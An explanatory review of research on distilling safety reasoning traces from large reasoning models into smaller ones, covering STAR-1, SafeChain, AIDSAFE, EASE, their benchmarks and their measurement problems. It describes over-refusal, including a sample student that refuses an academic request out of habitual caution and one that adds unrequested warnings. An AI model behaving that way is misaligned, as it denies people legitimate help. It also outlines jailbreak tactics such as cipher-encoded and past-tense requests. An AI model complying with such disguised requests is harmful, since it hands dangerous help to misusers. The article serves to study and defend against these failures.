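# Distilling safety reasoning traces from large reasoning models into smaller models

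## What safety reasoning traces are and how they are distilled

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's openly released R1 are early examples. When someone asks such a model for help with something dangerous, part of its written reasoning tends to be about whether to help, and that part is a safety reasoning trace. Since early 2025, several research groups have collected these traces from large models and trained smaller open models to reproduce them, hoping that the smaller models would refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. This process is called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the smaller model as the student.

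*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model's output as a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. Special markers show where the trace starts and ends. DeepSeek-R1 shows the trace to the user and OpenAI's o-series hides it, but both generate the trace and the answer in the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model does not write a trace before its answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model must decide whether to refuse before the first word of its reply, while a reasoning model could decide at any point in the trace.

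### One trace, start to finish

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, a dataset of a thousand safety traces, use as an example a user who asks how to write a deceptive email that steals banking details. Their pipeline files this request under privacy and personal data. The policy for that category is short. It states an objective (protect personal information) and three rules: refuse when the user wants to obtain or leak someone's personal information, mask any such information that turns up in the conversation, and otherwise give out only public, non-identifying facts. Here is an illustrative trace for the request, modelled on a full one that Wang and colleagues print for a user who wants to find witnesses and threaten them:

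> Okay, the user wants an email that tricks people into handing over their bank details. The privacy policy applies, and under rule 1 I should refuse when someone is after personal information. The words "deceptive" and "steal" make the purpose clear. Could I help with part of it? No, because a sample email would itself be harmful. I should decline and briefly give the reason.

The model restates the request, picks a policy, cites one rule, matches the rule to the user's wording, considers a partial answer and reaches a verdict. The answer follows the closing marker and consists of an apology and a sentence on why phishing hurts people. In the real witness example, the reasoning is about 150 words long and the answer is 27.

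The privacy rule is a slightly odd fit here. Wang and colleagues also have a policy on criminal behaviour that mentions fraud in its definition and would fit at least as well. The teacher reasons from whichever policy the pipeline gives it, so the student will also learn how the pipeline sorts requests into categories.

### The recipe and the loss

Published versions differ in detail, but most follow the same six steps.

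1. Collect prompts, mainly harmful requests from existing safety datasets, and sort them by type of harm.
2. Show the teacher each prompt together with the policy for its type. Wang and colleagues instruct the teacher to cite the relevant passages, leave out the irrelevant ones, and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. They also ask it to treat the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user".
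3. Record the teacher's reasoning and its answer.
4. Filter the records with another model. Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o grade each one for safety, for use of the right rules, and for reasoning that is coherent and agrees with the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, use Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, which is to say a separate classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless.
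5. Delete the policy from each record, so that only prompt, reasoning and answer remain. (Some groups do this before filtering.)
6. Fine-tune the student on what is left.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the example outputs token by token. Write $p$ for the prompt, $\pi$ for the policy, $c$ for the reasoning and $r$ for the answer. The teacher produced $c$ and $r$ with both $p$ and $\pi$ in view. If $y$ is the reasoning followed by the answer, and $D$ the filtered dataset, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to lower

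$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(p,c,r)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t}\right), \qquad y = c \oplus r .$$

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. At each position, the student assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Prompt tokens add nothing, because the student doesn't need to learn to write harmful requests.

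That formula does not include the policy $\pi$, so the student has to recall rules instead of looking them up. When the teacher wrote "rule 1 tells me to refuse", it could copy from rule 1 in its prompt. The student is given only the request for a phishing email. To assign those same words a high probability, it must have learned which policy applies to this sort of request and roughly what that policy requires. This also has a practical benefit, because a model that needs every policy in its prompt is slow to run and may miss the relevant passage, as Pathmanathan and Huang note.

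But a student that has learned the rule and one that has picked up a habit of writing "the privacy policy applies" after the word "steal" can reach a similar loss on the same examples, because the formula doesn't measure how the student arrives at its predictions. The loss is also summed over tokens, and the witness example has more than five words of reasoning for every word of answer, so most of the training signal concerns how the teacher words its deliberation and little of it concerns the verdict. Nearly every dispute about what the student has learned stems from these two properties of the loss.

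### From OpenAI's method to open models

The recipe comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (20 December 2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series models to follow its safety rules. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained on any safety data. It put the relevant rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), let the model respond, then removed the system prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining text. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules to score the model's outputs. No human wrote or labelled any of the reasoning.

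Developers had used written rules before. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges outputs against a list of principles, and those judgments become training labels. The training data doesn't include the rules, so the model being trained has to infer them from many labelled examples. OpenAI changed this by adding reasoning that quotes the rules to the training text.

The sample trace that OpenAI published shows the kind of reasoning it is aiming for. A user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot trace them, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests otherwise, identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. A list of forbidden words would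 not have caught this request, though OpenAI did choose the example.

In that original method, the teacher and student were the same model, which learned to apply the rules without being shown them. The open work that began in 2025 mostly uses a different, stronger model as the teacher, as Pathmanathan and Huang make explicit. Typically, the teacher is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the student is a Qwen or Llama model with 1.5 to 32 billion. Wang and colleagues also stop after supervised fine-tuning, without using reinforcement learning to correct errors left by imitation. They had to write their own rules, eight short policies based on the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

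When the teacher and student are different models, choosing a better teacher does not guarantee a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang tested seven teachers on six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but the students' safety did not consistently increase with the teacher's size or ability. Small teachers consistently damaged the students' general ability. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

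### Why R1-distilled models refuse so little

Most of this work tries to fix safety problems in the R1-distilled models. DeepSeek made these smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 outputs from its large model, R1 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems and for placing the reasoning between the right markers. A later stage added a safety reward for both the reasoning and the answer, using a model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the distilled models had no reinforcement learning and, as far as DeepSeek's documentation shows, no safety training of their own.

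These models reason well but are poor at refusing harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues compared five of them with the ordinary instruction-tuned ("Instruct") models of the same family and size. The figures below are safety rates, the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe response, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Family and size | Instruct model | R1-distilled model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
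| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 19.6 |

Although the averages don't show it, the R1-distilled models mainly lack the ability to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which consists of such requests, the 7B model's score falls from 95.5 to 36.1. On WildJailbreak, where the prompts are jailbreaks (worded to get a model to comply with what it would otherwise refuse), it falls only from 57.2 to 50.0, because the Instruct model was already weak there.

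According to Jiang and colleagues, the five models in the table all descend from base or mathematics models that had not become Instruct models. The 7B model, for example, comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These models never had the Instruct model's refusals, so the table should not be read as a before-and-after comparison. The 70B model is a better test of whether distillation removes refusals, because DeepSeek built it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had been through safety training. Jiang and colleagues took 350 pairs of responses from the Llama model and the distilled model and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer. GPT-4o chose the Llama model's response in 45.7% of the comparisons, and the distilled model's responses counted as safe in 32.3%. Learning to reason from R1's outputs can therefore also weaken refusals that a model already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in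 *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, likewise found a drop in every safety test they ran on an R1-distilled model, and concluded that such models need further safety training.

The students did not learn much safety from R1 either. Jiang and colleagues measured a safety rate of 84.7% for R1 on StrongREJECT and between 19.2% and 55.3% for its six students. Training on 800,000 examples taught the students R1's mathematical skills but not most of its refusals, which is why researchers write a separate set of safety examples.

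### How researchers measure the result

The safety rate is the share of prompts that draw a safe response. Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe one, so lower is better. Both should be read alongside over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety rate. A model can also have a low over-refusal rate because it refuses very little, including harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 7B R1-distilled model before any safety training and found an over-refusal rate of 0.8% but an average attack success rate of 63.3%. The model complied with 60% of the harmful questions even without a jailbreak.

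StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are benchmarks that recur throughout the literature. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, which has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Its makers checked that the major providers' models at the time refused every prompt, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes responses easy to grade. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which is far larger, with 262,000 pairs of prompt and response. Its prompts are harmful or harmless, and either direct or disguised with jailbreak tactics that the researchers collected from real chat logs. It serves as both training data and a test. Wang and colleagues took training prompts from it and tested on 250 of its jailbreaks, after removing training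 prompts that closely resembled test ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts of ten types that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person, to catch models that answer everything. It distinguishes full refusal from partial refusal, where a model objects and then helps anyway. Later users treat this distinction differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a partial refusal as half. Zhang and colleagues train on 100 of the safe prompts and test on the remaining 150, so their student models have been trained on questions similar to those in the test.

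Reading thousands of long responses by hand is impractical, so another model usually scores them. StrongREJECT's own scorer is a language model that gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages its ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, its scores differed from theirs by 0.077 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.580 for a search for stock refusal phrases. Many distillation papers nevertheless keep the StrongREJECT prompts but replace the scorer with Llama Guard. Jiang and colleagues checked Llama Guard against 272 hand-labelled responses from reasoning models and found it correct on 88.2% of them. An error rate of roughly one in eight is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could easily hide a difference of two or three points between training methods. Results also depend on whether the judge reads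 the reasoning trace. In the same study, 22.4% of R1-family responses to StrongREJECT prompts paired unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, and those count as safe only if the judge ignores the trace.

All this makes it risky to compare results across papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions rest on attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report an extreme case in which one type of attack had a 96.0% success rate when scored by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by a model acting as judge. Comparisons within one paper that use the same judge and prompts are more trustworthy.

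Researchers who accept the same results still disagree about what the student learns from the teacher. Some think it learns the rules and how to apply them, even to requests unlike any in its training data. Others draw on Zhang and colleagues' finding that short or template reasoning works about as well as long reasoning, and argue that the traces mostly elicit refusals the student already knew how to give. A third view is that the student would do better to learn from its own outputs, because the teacher's traces are written in a style unfamiliar to it.

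## The case that policy-based traces teach judgment

Bare-refusal training pairs harmful prompts with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which don't identify what made the prompts harmful. Researchers who favour policy-based traces argue that a model trained this way learns only which prompts to reject, and fails once a user rewords the request. They argue that if the training text also states a rule and matches it to the user's words, the student can apply the rule to new requests. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi et al., 2025) concludes that reasoning gets a model to understand the policies, whereas ordinary safety training leaves it with "surface-level safety heuristics". *EASE* (Shi, Wang et al., 2025) calls refusal training "shallow alignment" for the same reason. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan et al., 2025) cites work by Andriushchenko and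 Flammarion on harmful requests reworded in the past tense as evidence that bare refusals generalise poorly.

If policy-based traces teach judgment, they should help most with disguised requests, whose wording reveals little about their purpose. Deleting the reasoning from the training data should make students worse. Traces that apply a written policy should also beat traces that don't, and a student's behaviour should change when the policy changes. Researchers have tested the first two predictions fairly directly but have hardly tested the last.

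### Traces written without a policy

Jiang and colleagues gave their teacher no policy when they built SafeChain. They drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, had the 70B R1-distilled model answer each one five times, and checked the responses with Llama Guard. They kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random. That left 40,000 examples.

This filter removed the prompts to which the teacher responded inconsistently, which would presumably be the most useful ones for teaching a student to judge hard cases. In a separate test, the same teacher gave five safe responses out of five to only 52% of a small sample of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts, so the 80% survival rate suggests that many of the 50,000 prompts were harmless.

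SafeChain's students improved modestly. The 7B R1-distilled model's safety rate rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak, and the 8B model gained 14 to 16 points on each. Those figures are close to the teacher's (55.3% and 67.2%), so the teacher's safety may have limited how much the students could improve.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the same two models on the same 40,000 prompts with plain answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning. These students were far safer, at 95.2% and 96.8% for the 7B model. This result doesn't settle whether reasoning teaches safety, because the comparison changes both the author and the format of the answers, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. Training on the plain answers also lowered the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%,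 while the SafeChain version scored 39.6%. SafeChain therefore shows that traces in the student's usual format protect its other skills, but it is weak evidence that they teach the student when to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues used the same 70B teacher but chose students that were not reasoning models: six Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They collected traces on ordinary instructions and on harmful ones, with an instruction reminding the teacher to keep safety in mind. Each step of a trace ends in a tag that marks the step as safe, as unsafe, or as needing a rethink. The teacher proposed tags for its own steps, and a guard model then corrected them. A second training loss, added to the ordinary one, pushes the student towards the right tag:

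$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tag}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\log P(t^{+}\mid x,y) - \log P(t^{-}\mid x,y)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text so far, $t^{+}$ the correct tag, $t^{-}$ its opposite, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The expression inside the logarithm simplifies to $P(t^{+})/(P(t^{+})+P(t^{-}))$, the correct tag's share of the probability that the student assigns to the two tags. If the student assigns the correct tag a probability of 0.6 and the opposite tag 0.2, that share is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29.

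Across three kinds of jailbreak and six students, the attack success rate fell by an average of 56 percentage points. Before training, for instance, Qwen2 7B complied with 92% of harmful requests wrapped in hand-written jailbreaks from the internet; afterwards, it complied with none. Most students ended up safer than their teacher, against which the same jailbreaks succeeded 28% of the time.

But the reasoning probably doesn't account for all of this. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tags and their loss term and trained on the plain traces, attack success on the hand-written jailbreaks rose from 37% to 82% for the 7B Vicuna model and from 17% to 52% for Mistral. Before any training, the rates were 92% and 66%. In these two students, most of the protection came from the tags, which are a guard model's step-by-step labels. The tags made much less difference for Llama and Qwen. Zhu and colleagues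 also compared their method with filters and prompt-scrambling defences, but none of these involves training the model. To support the argument, they would have needed to compare it with a student trained on bare refusals to the same prompts.

### Several agents deliberating over a policy

Kumarage and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, do make that comparison. Their method, AIDSAFE, also gives the teacher written policies, five short ones covering hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and being helpful and respectful. One copy of Mixtral 8x22B, an open non-reasoning model, lists the user's stated and unstated intentions and drafts some reasoning and an answer. Two copies then take turns correcting and extending the draft until one signals agreement or they reach the round limit. A final copy deletes steps that are repetitive, deceptive or in conflict with the policies.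 Kumarage and colleagues added this last stage partly because they worried that traces that repeatedly reconsidered the answer would teach students to over-refuse. The process takes about 35 seconds per prompt on four data-centre GPUs.

In one study, researchers produced 5,000 traces on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and 5,000 on ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of both models on the source datasets' existing answers, without reasoning. On harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Mistral's safety rate was 31.0% before training, 33.5% after training on answers alone and 86.0% after training on traces. On jailbroken StrongREJECT prompts, the rates were 51.1%, 67.0% and 94.0%. Neither test closely resembles the training data, which contained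 no jailbreaks, so this is the sort of transfer we would expect if the traces teach judgment.

The Qwen results make the comparison look less fair. Qwen was already safe on WildChat, at 95.5%. Training on bare answers lowered that to 59.4%, while training on traces left it at 96.5%. Kumarage and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary safety training can overwrite what a model already knows and that reasoning prevents this. The BeaverTails answers may instead have been poor training data. "Safe" answers that make a safe model much less safe are a weak baseline, and the students that learned from traces also got new answers, which Mixtral wrote with the policies in view, so the answers differed as well as the reasoning. Qwen also lost 15 points on a general knowledge test after learning from traces, and 20 after learning from bare answers. Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating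 chain-of-thought training data* puts the average benchmark improvement at 29%, which doesn't show how differently the two students fared.

A second comparison in the same work is cleaner because the teacher model and the policies stay fixed while the quality of the reasoning varies. Kumarage and colleagues had a single copy of Mixtral write traces under the same policies, without deliberation. Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as grader, rated these traces about as relevant, coherent and complete as the deliberated ones but less faithful to the policies (3.85 against 4.27 out of 5). Students trained on them were about as safe as students trained on the deliberated traces, but they refused harmless requests noticeably more often. This supports the claim about judgment better than AIDSAFE's headline safety rates do, because the difference is in how well students distinguish harmless requests from harmful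 ones.

### How STAR-1 cuts half a million prompts to a thousand

Wang and colleagues took the policy-based approach furthest on reasoning models. They began with 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 public datasets, written by people, generated by models or built from templates. Because many were near-copies, they removed prompts that shared long runs of words, then those with similar vocabulary, then those with similar meaning as measured by a small embedding model. This left 40,961 prompts.

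GPT-4o sorted these prompts into eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. Wang and colleagues set aside prompts that fitted none, including politically contested ones. Each category has its own policy, and the policies call for more than refusals. The self-harm policy requires sympathy and a helpline. Under the intellectual property policy, offering a summary is preferable to refusing outright. The harassment policy lets the model discuss hateful language in an academic setting, and suggests asking a clarifying question if the user's purpose is unclear. A student model that had learned these policies would therefore respond differently to different kinds of risky request.

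DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each prompt, and GPT-4o scored every example from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the rules and quality of reasoning. Only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three criteria, just under 6% of the total, were kept.

The last cut was for balance. For an example $x$, let $p_s(x)$ be the share of the current dataset that comes from the same source, and $p_c(x)$ the share in the same harm category. Wang and colleagues define

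$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

when neither share is below average. In all other cases the score is 0. Suppose one source supplies 30% of the examples and one category makes up 20%, both above average. An example belonging to both scores 0.06. Another from the same source, in a category with a 15% share, scores 0.045. An example from a source with a 2% share scores 0 whatever its category, which protects rare sources. The procedure removes the example with the highest score, recalculates, and repeats until 1,000 remain. Despite the name, $P_{\text{discard}}$ works as a ranking, and no random draw takes place.

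Training on the result takes little compute. Five passes through 1,000 examples require 40 parameter updates, which take 45 minutes on eight workstation GPUs for the 8B model.

### What STAR-1's students gained

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all five R1-distilled models from 1.5B to 32B. The safety column shows the average score on four benchmarks: StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak, WildChat, and JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The reasoning column shows the average score on five tests of math, coding, science, and general knowledge.

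| R1-distilled student | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety rises by 40 points and reasoning falls by 1.1. The individual changes in reasoning are small enough to be partly noise. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so the 7B model's drop there from 46.7% to 40.0% is a difference of two questions. The 32B model also lost two questions on that test, but improved overall because it did better at coding and science.

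After training, all five students were safer than the Instruct models of the same size. Most of that lead comes from jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the 7B student reached 87.6%, against 57.2% for its Instruct counterpart, and the 32B student reached 93.6%, against 69.6%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model recognize a disguised harmful request. But WildJailbreak also supplied training prompts, so the students could have seen the same tricks in training even without seeing near-copies of the test prompts. On WildChat, which supplied no training prompts, the students gained 21 points on average, compared with 35 on WildJailbreak.

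A thousand policy-based examples also did better than SafeChain's 40,000. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on the 1.5B and 7B students, where they also tested a version of STAR-1 whose examples averaged 7.7 out of 10 in GPT-4o's scoring.

| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
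| STAR-1, 1,000 lower-scored examples | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, the final 1,000 | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Forty times as much SafeChain data added only three to five points, so a lack of data does not explain SafeChain's weaker results. Wang and colleagues credit the policies, because their traces cite specific rules and SafeChain's do not. They may be right, but the two datasets also differ in their teacher (the full R1 versus a 70B model distilled from it), their prompts (18 sources of harmful requests versus a single mixed source) and their filters. Any of these differences could account for a good part of the 25-point gap between the two sets of 1,000. The advantage of the lower-scored STAR-1 examples is also uneven. With the 1.5B student, they beat the SafeChain sample by 38 points on JBB-Behaviors but trailed it slightly on WildChat and WildJailbreak, the two tests with messier prompts. If citing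 rules taught a transferable skill, the advantage should have appeared on those tests too.

The 12-point gap between high-scored and lower-scored examples has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to stronger reasoning. But GPT-4o's score also reflects whether the answer is safe, so the lower-scored set probably contains more answers that help a little with something harmful. Student models that copy those answers would become less safe however good the reasoning was.

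### Taking the reasoning out

Wang and colleagues also deleted the reasoning from all 1,000 examples, kept the prompts and answers, and trained again with the same settings. They ran this test on three R1-distilled students and the three corresponding Instruct models.

| Student | Before | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
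| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Without the reasoning, the R1-distilled students scored 18.5 points lower on average. The loss was 36.2 points for the 1.5B student, 14.1 for the 7B and 5.1 for the 8B. Training on the answers alone produced about a third of the 1.5B student's improvement, 71% of the 7B's and 87% of the 8B's. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models need safety reasoning in their training data, and suggest that larger models learn safe behaviour more easily without detailed reasoning. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B and 8B students, which come from different model families, are nearly the same size.

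The result reverses for the Instruct models, which gained 10.7 points on average with the reasoning and 14.3 without it. The difference is clearest on jailbreaks, where the reasoning ought to help most. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 73.2% on WildJailbreak to 87.2% with traces and 99.6% with answers only. Wang and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar style of output disrupts the safety behavior these models already have.

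The simplest explanation for both results is that students learn best from text in the format they normally produce. R1-distilled models learned mostly from outputs that open with a trace, and Instruct models learned from direct answers. An R1-distilled student trained only on answers may still open a trace, but its new training data has no examples of what to write there. Removing the traces also removes most of the text that the student learns from. The test therefore shows that R1-distilled students, especially small ones, do better when safety examples include a trace, but not that the trace's content matters, because a trace with no policy in it would also have restored the format. For the Instruct models, Wang and colleagues report only safety rates on this test, and a model that is safe on 99.6% of jailbreaks may also be refusing many harmless requests.

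Later work has not settled the question. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a similar test and finds that the effect varies between models. For Qwen3 0.6B, a very small reasoning model, removing the safety reasoning lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 29.6% to 27.0%, but also lowered the model's reasoning score from 44.0% to 42.0%. A possible cause, which the paper suggests but does not test, is that switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones disrupts the model's reasoning habits.

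### Reasoning only about disguised requests

Shi and colleagues note that a small model on a phone is slow if it deliberates about every request, and that most requests don't need deliberation. Their method, EASE, trains Instruct models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to reason about jailbreaks and answer everything else directly.

Training has two phases. In the first, the student learns from policy-based traces on 10,000 of the prompts that Wang and colleagues collected. The teacher is a 14B R1-distilled model. Shi and colleagues chose it after finding that a 7B teacher made too many mistakes and that larger reasoning models taught a 1.5B student less well, perhaps because their reasoning was too complex for it to imitate. In the second phase, they test the original student on 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training set, and the teacher writes traces for 1,500 of those that succeed.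 The student then trains on these traces together with 1,000 plainly harmful requests paired with short refusals and 1,750 ordinary requests paired with direct answers.

The comparison includes student models trained on refusals alone and student models trained to reason about everything. The figures are attack success rates on WildJailbreak's 2,000 test jailbreaks, so a lower figure means a safer model.

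| Instruct student | Before | Bare refusals | Traces for all requests | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.79 | 23.26 | 11.70 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.70 | 18.50 | 11.20 | 5.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.50 | 12.73 | 11.10 | 3.35 |

Traces beat bare refusals for all three students, though by under two points for Llama. On StrongREJECT's undisguised requests, there was almost no room to improve because bare refusals had already cut attack success to between 0.7% and 1.6%. Reasoning therefore helped on disguised requests and hardly at all on plain ones, much as its supporters would expect. EASE's further lead over universal reasoning is harder to interpret, because its students had trained on WildJailbreak prompts chosen because they had fooled those students. On a separate set of jailbreaks from online forums, the 1.5B EASE student did slightly worse than the one that reasoned about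 everything.

These results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Both groups trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and tested it on WildJailbreak with Llama Guard as judge. The students trained on traces were safe on 89.6% and 88.3% of prompts, while those trained only on answers were safe on 92.8% and 76.7%. The groups therefore disagree about whether traces help Instruct models mainly because their answer-only students performed so differently. The cause of that difference is unclear, because the groups used different teachers, filters, numbers of examples and test samples, and neither reported over-refusal for its answer-only students.

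EASE reduced token use, as it was designed to. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, students that reasoned about everything wrote 317 to 340 tokens per question, while EASE students wrote 31 to 35, about as many as the original models. EASE students never started a reasoning trace on the general test questions, but they did on at most 4.5% of StrongREJECT prompts and about 80% of WildJailbreak prompts.

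That selectivity complicates the case for judgment. An EASE student selects which prompts to reason about before it has written any reasoning, so it must already have detected something suspicious in the prompts it selects. Much of the difficulty with jailbreaks is recognising a disguised harmful request, and the student does a good part of this without deliberating.

In one sample output that Shi and colleagues print, a novelist researching intimidation asks for a threatening letter aimed at a minority community. The EASE student refers to the harassment policy and raises the possibility of an academic purpose, but refuses because "the policy is strict, and I can't take the risk". Shi and colleagues took their policies from earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, whose harassment policy has provisions for academic discussion and for asking about an unclear purpose. The student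 mentions neither provision. In another example, a student trained to reason about everything completes a sentence about a family eating dessert. It picks the right option, then adds a reminder to avoid discriminatory language. Two examples prove little, but both look more like habitual caution than a policy applied to the case.

### Nobody has changed only the policy

The most direct way to test whether students learn a policy is to change only the policy. None of the five projects described here does this. STAR-1 and SafeChain differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the policy's effect. Kumarage and colleagues keep their policies fixed and vary how the teacher reasons about them, and Shi and colleagues vary when the student reasons.

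The nearest attempt is *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which compares teaching a model safety principles through detailed written rules with teaching them through example cases. It reports that adding cases during training made models less harmful and reduced over-refusal. This suggests that the form of the guidance matters, and that a long list of rules may not be the best form. But replacing rules with cases changes much more than what the rules permit, and the method applies reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning instead of training a student model to copy a teacher's.

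A cleaner experiment would use two policies that differ on one point. For example, one might allow a model to quote song lyrics at length and the other forbid it. The same teacher would write traces for the same prompts under each policy, and both sets would go through the same filter. If students learn the policy, the two models should respond differently to new requests for lyrics and similarly to everything else. If they learn a general wariness, they should respond similarly to all requests, including those for lyrics. A third student, trained on traces written without a policy, would show how much the policy adds.

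Without such an experiment, STAR-1's 40-point gain has at least two explanations. The students may have learned the eight policies, or they may have learned to mention a policy and refuse whenever a prompt sounds dangerous. Nearly every prompt in these safety tests should be refused under any mainstream policy, so both kinds of student would score about equally well.

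## The case that traces only switch on refusals the student already knows

Another possible explanation for STAR-1's gains is that the students already knew how to handle harmful requests. The R1-distilled models may recognise a harmful request but comply because 800,000 worked examples taught them to start solving whatever the user asks. On this view, a safety trace gets the student to stop and check the request but teaches it nothing new about harm, so a long trace that weighs policies would teach little more than a single sentence would.

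### Students that recognise harm and comply anyway

*R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) tested whether the 7B and 8B R1-distilled models can recognise harm at all. The models were given 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and asked, yes or no, whether each had harmful intent. They did about as well as Instruct models of similar size. Yet when harmful requests were put to them in the ordinary way, the R1-distilled models complied with about 80%.

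In and colleagues then added an instruction before each request, telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Compliance fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for the 7B model and from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8B. The same models trained on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, but not given the instruction, complied with 71.4% and 72.6% of requests. So one sentence in the prompt reduced compliance more than training on SafeChain's traces did, although the models still complied with over half of the requests.

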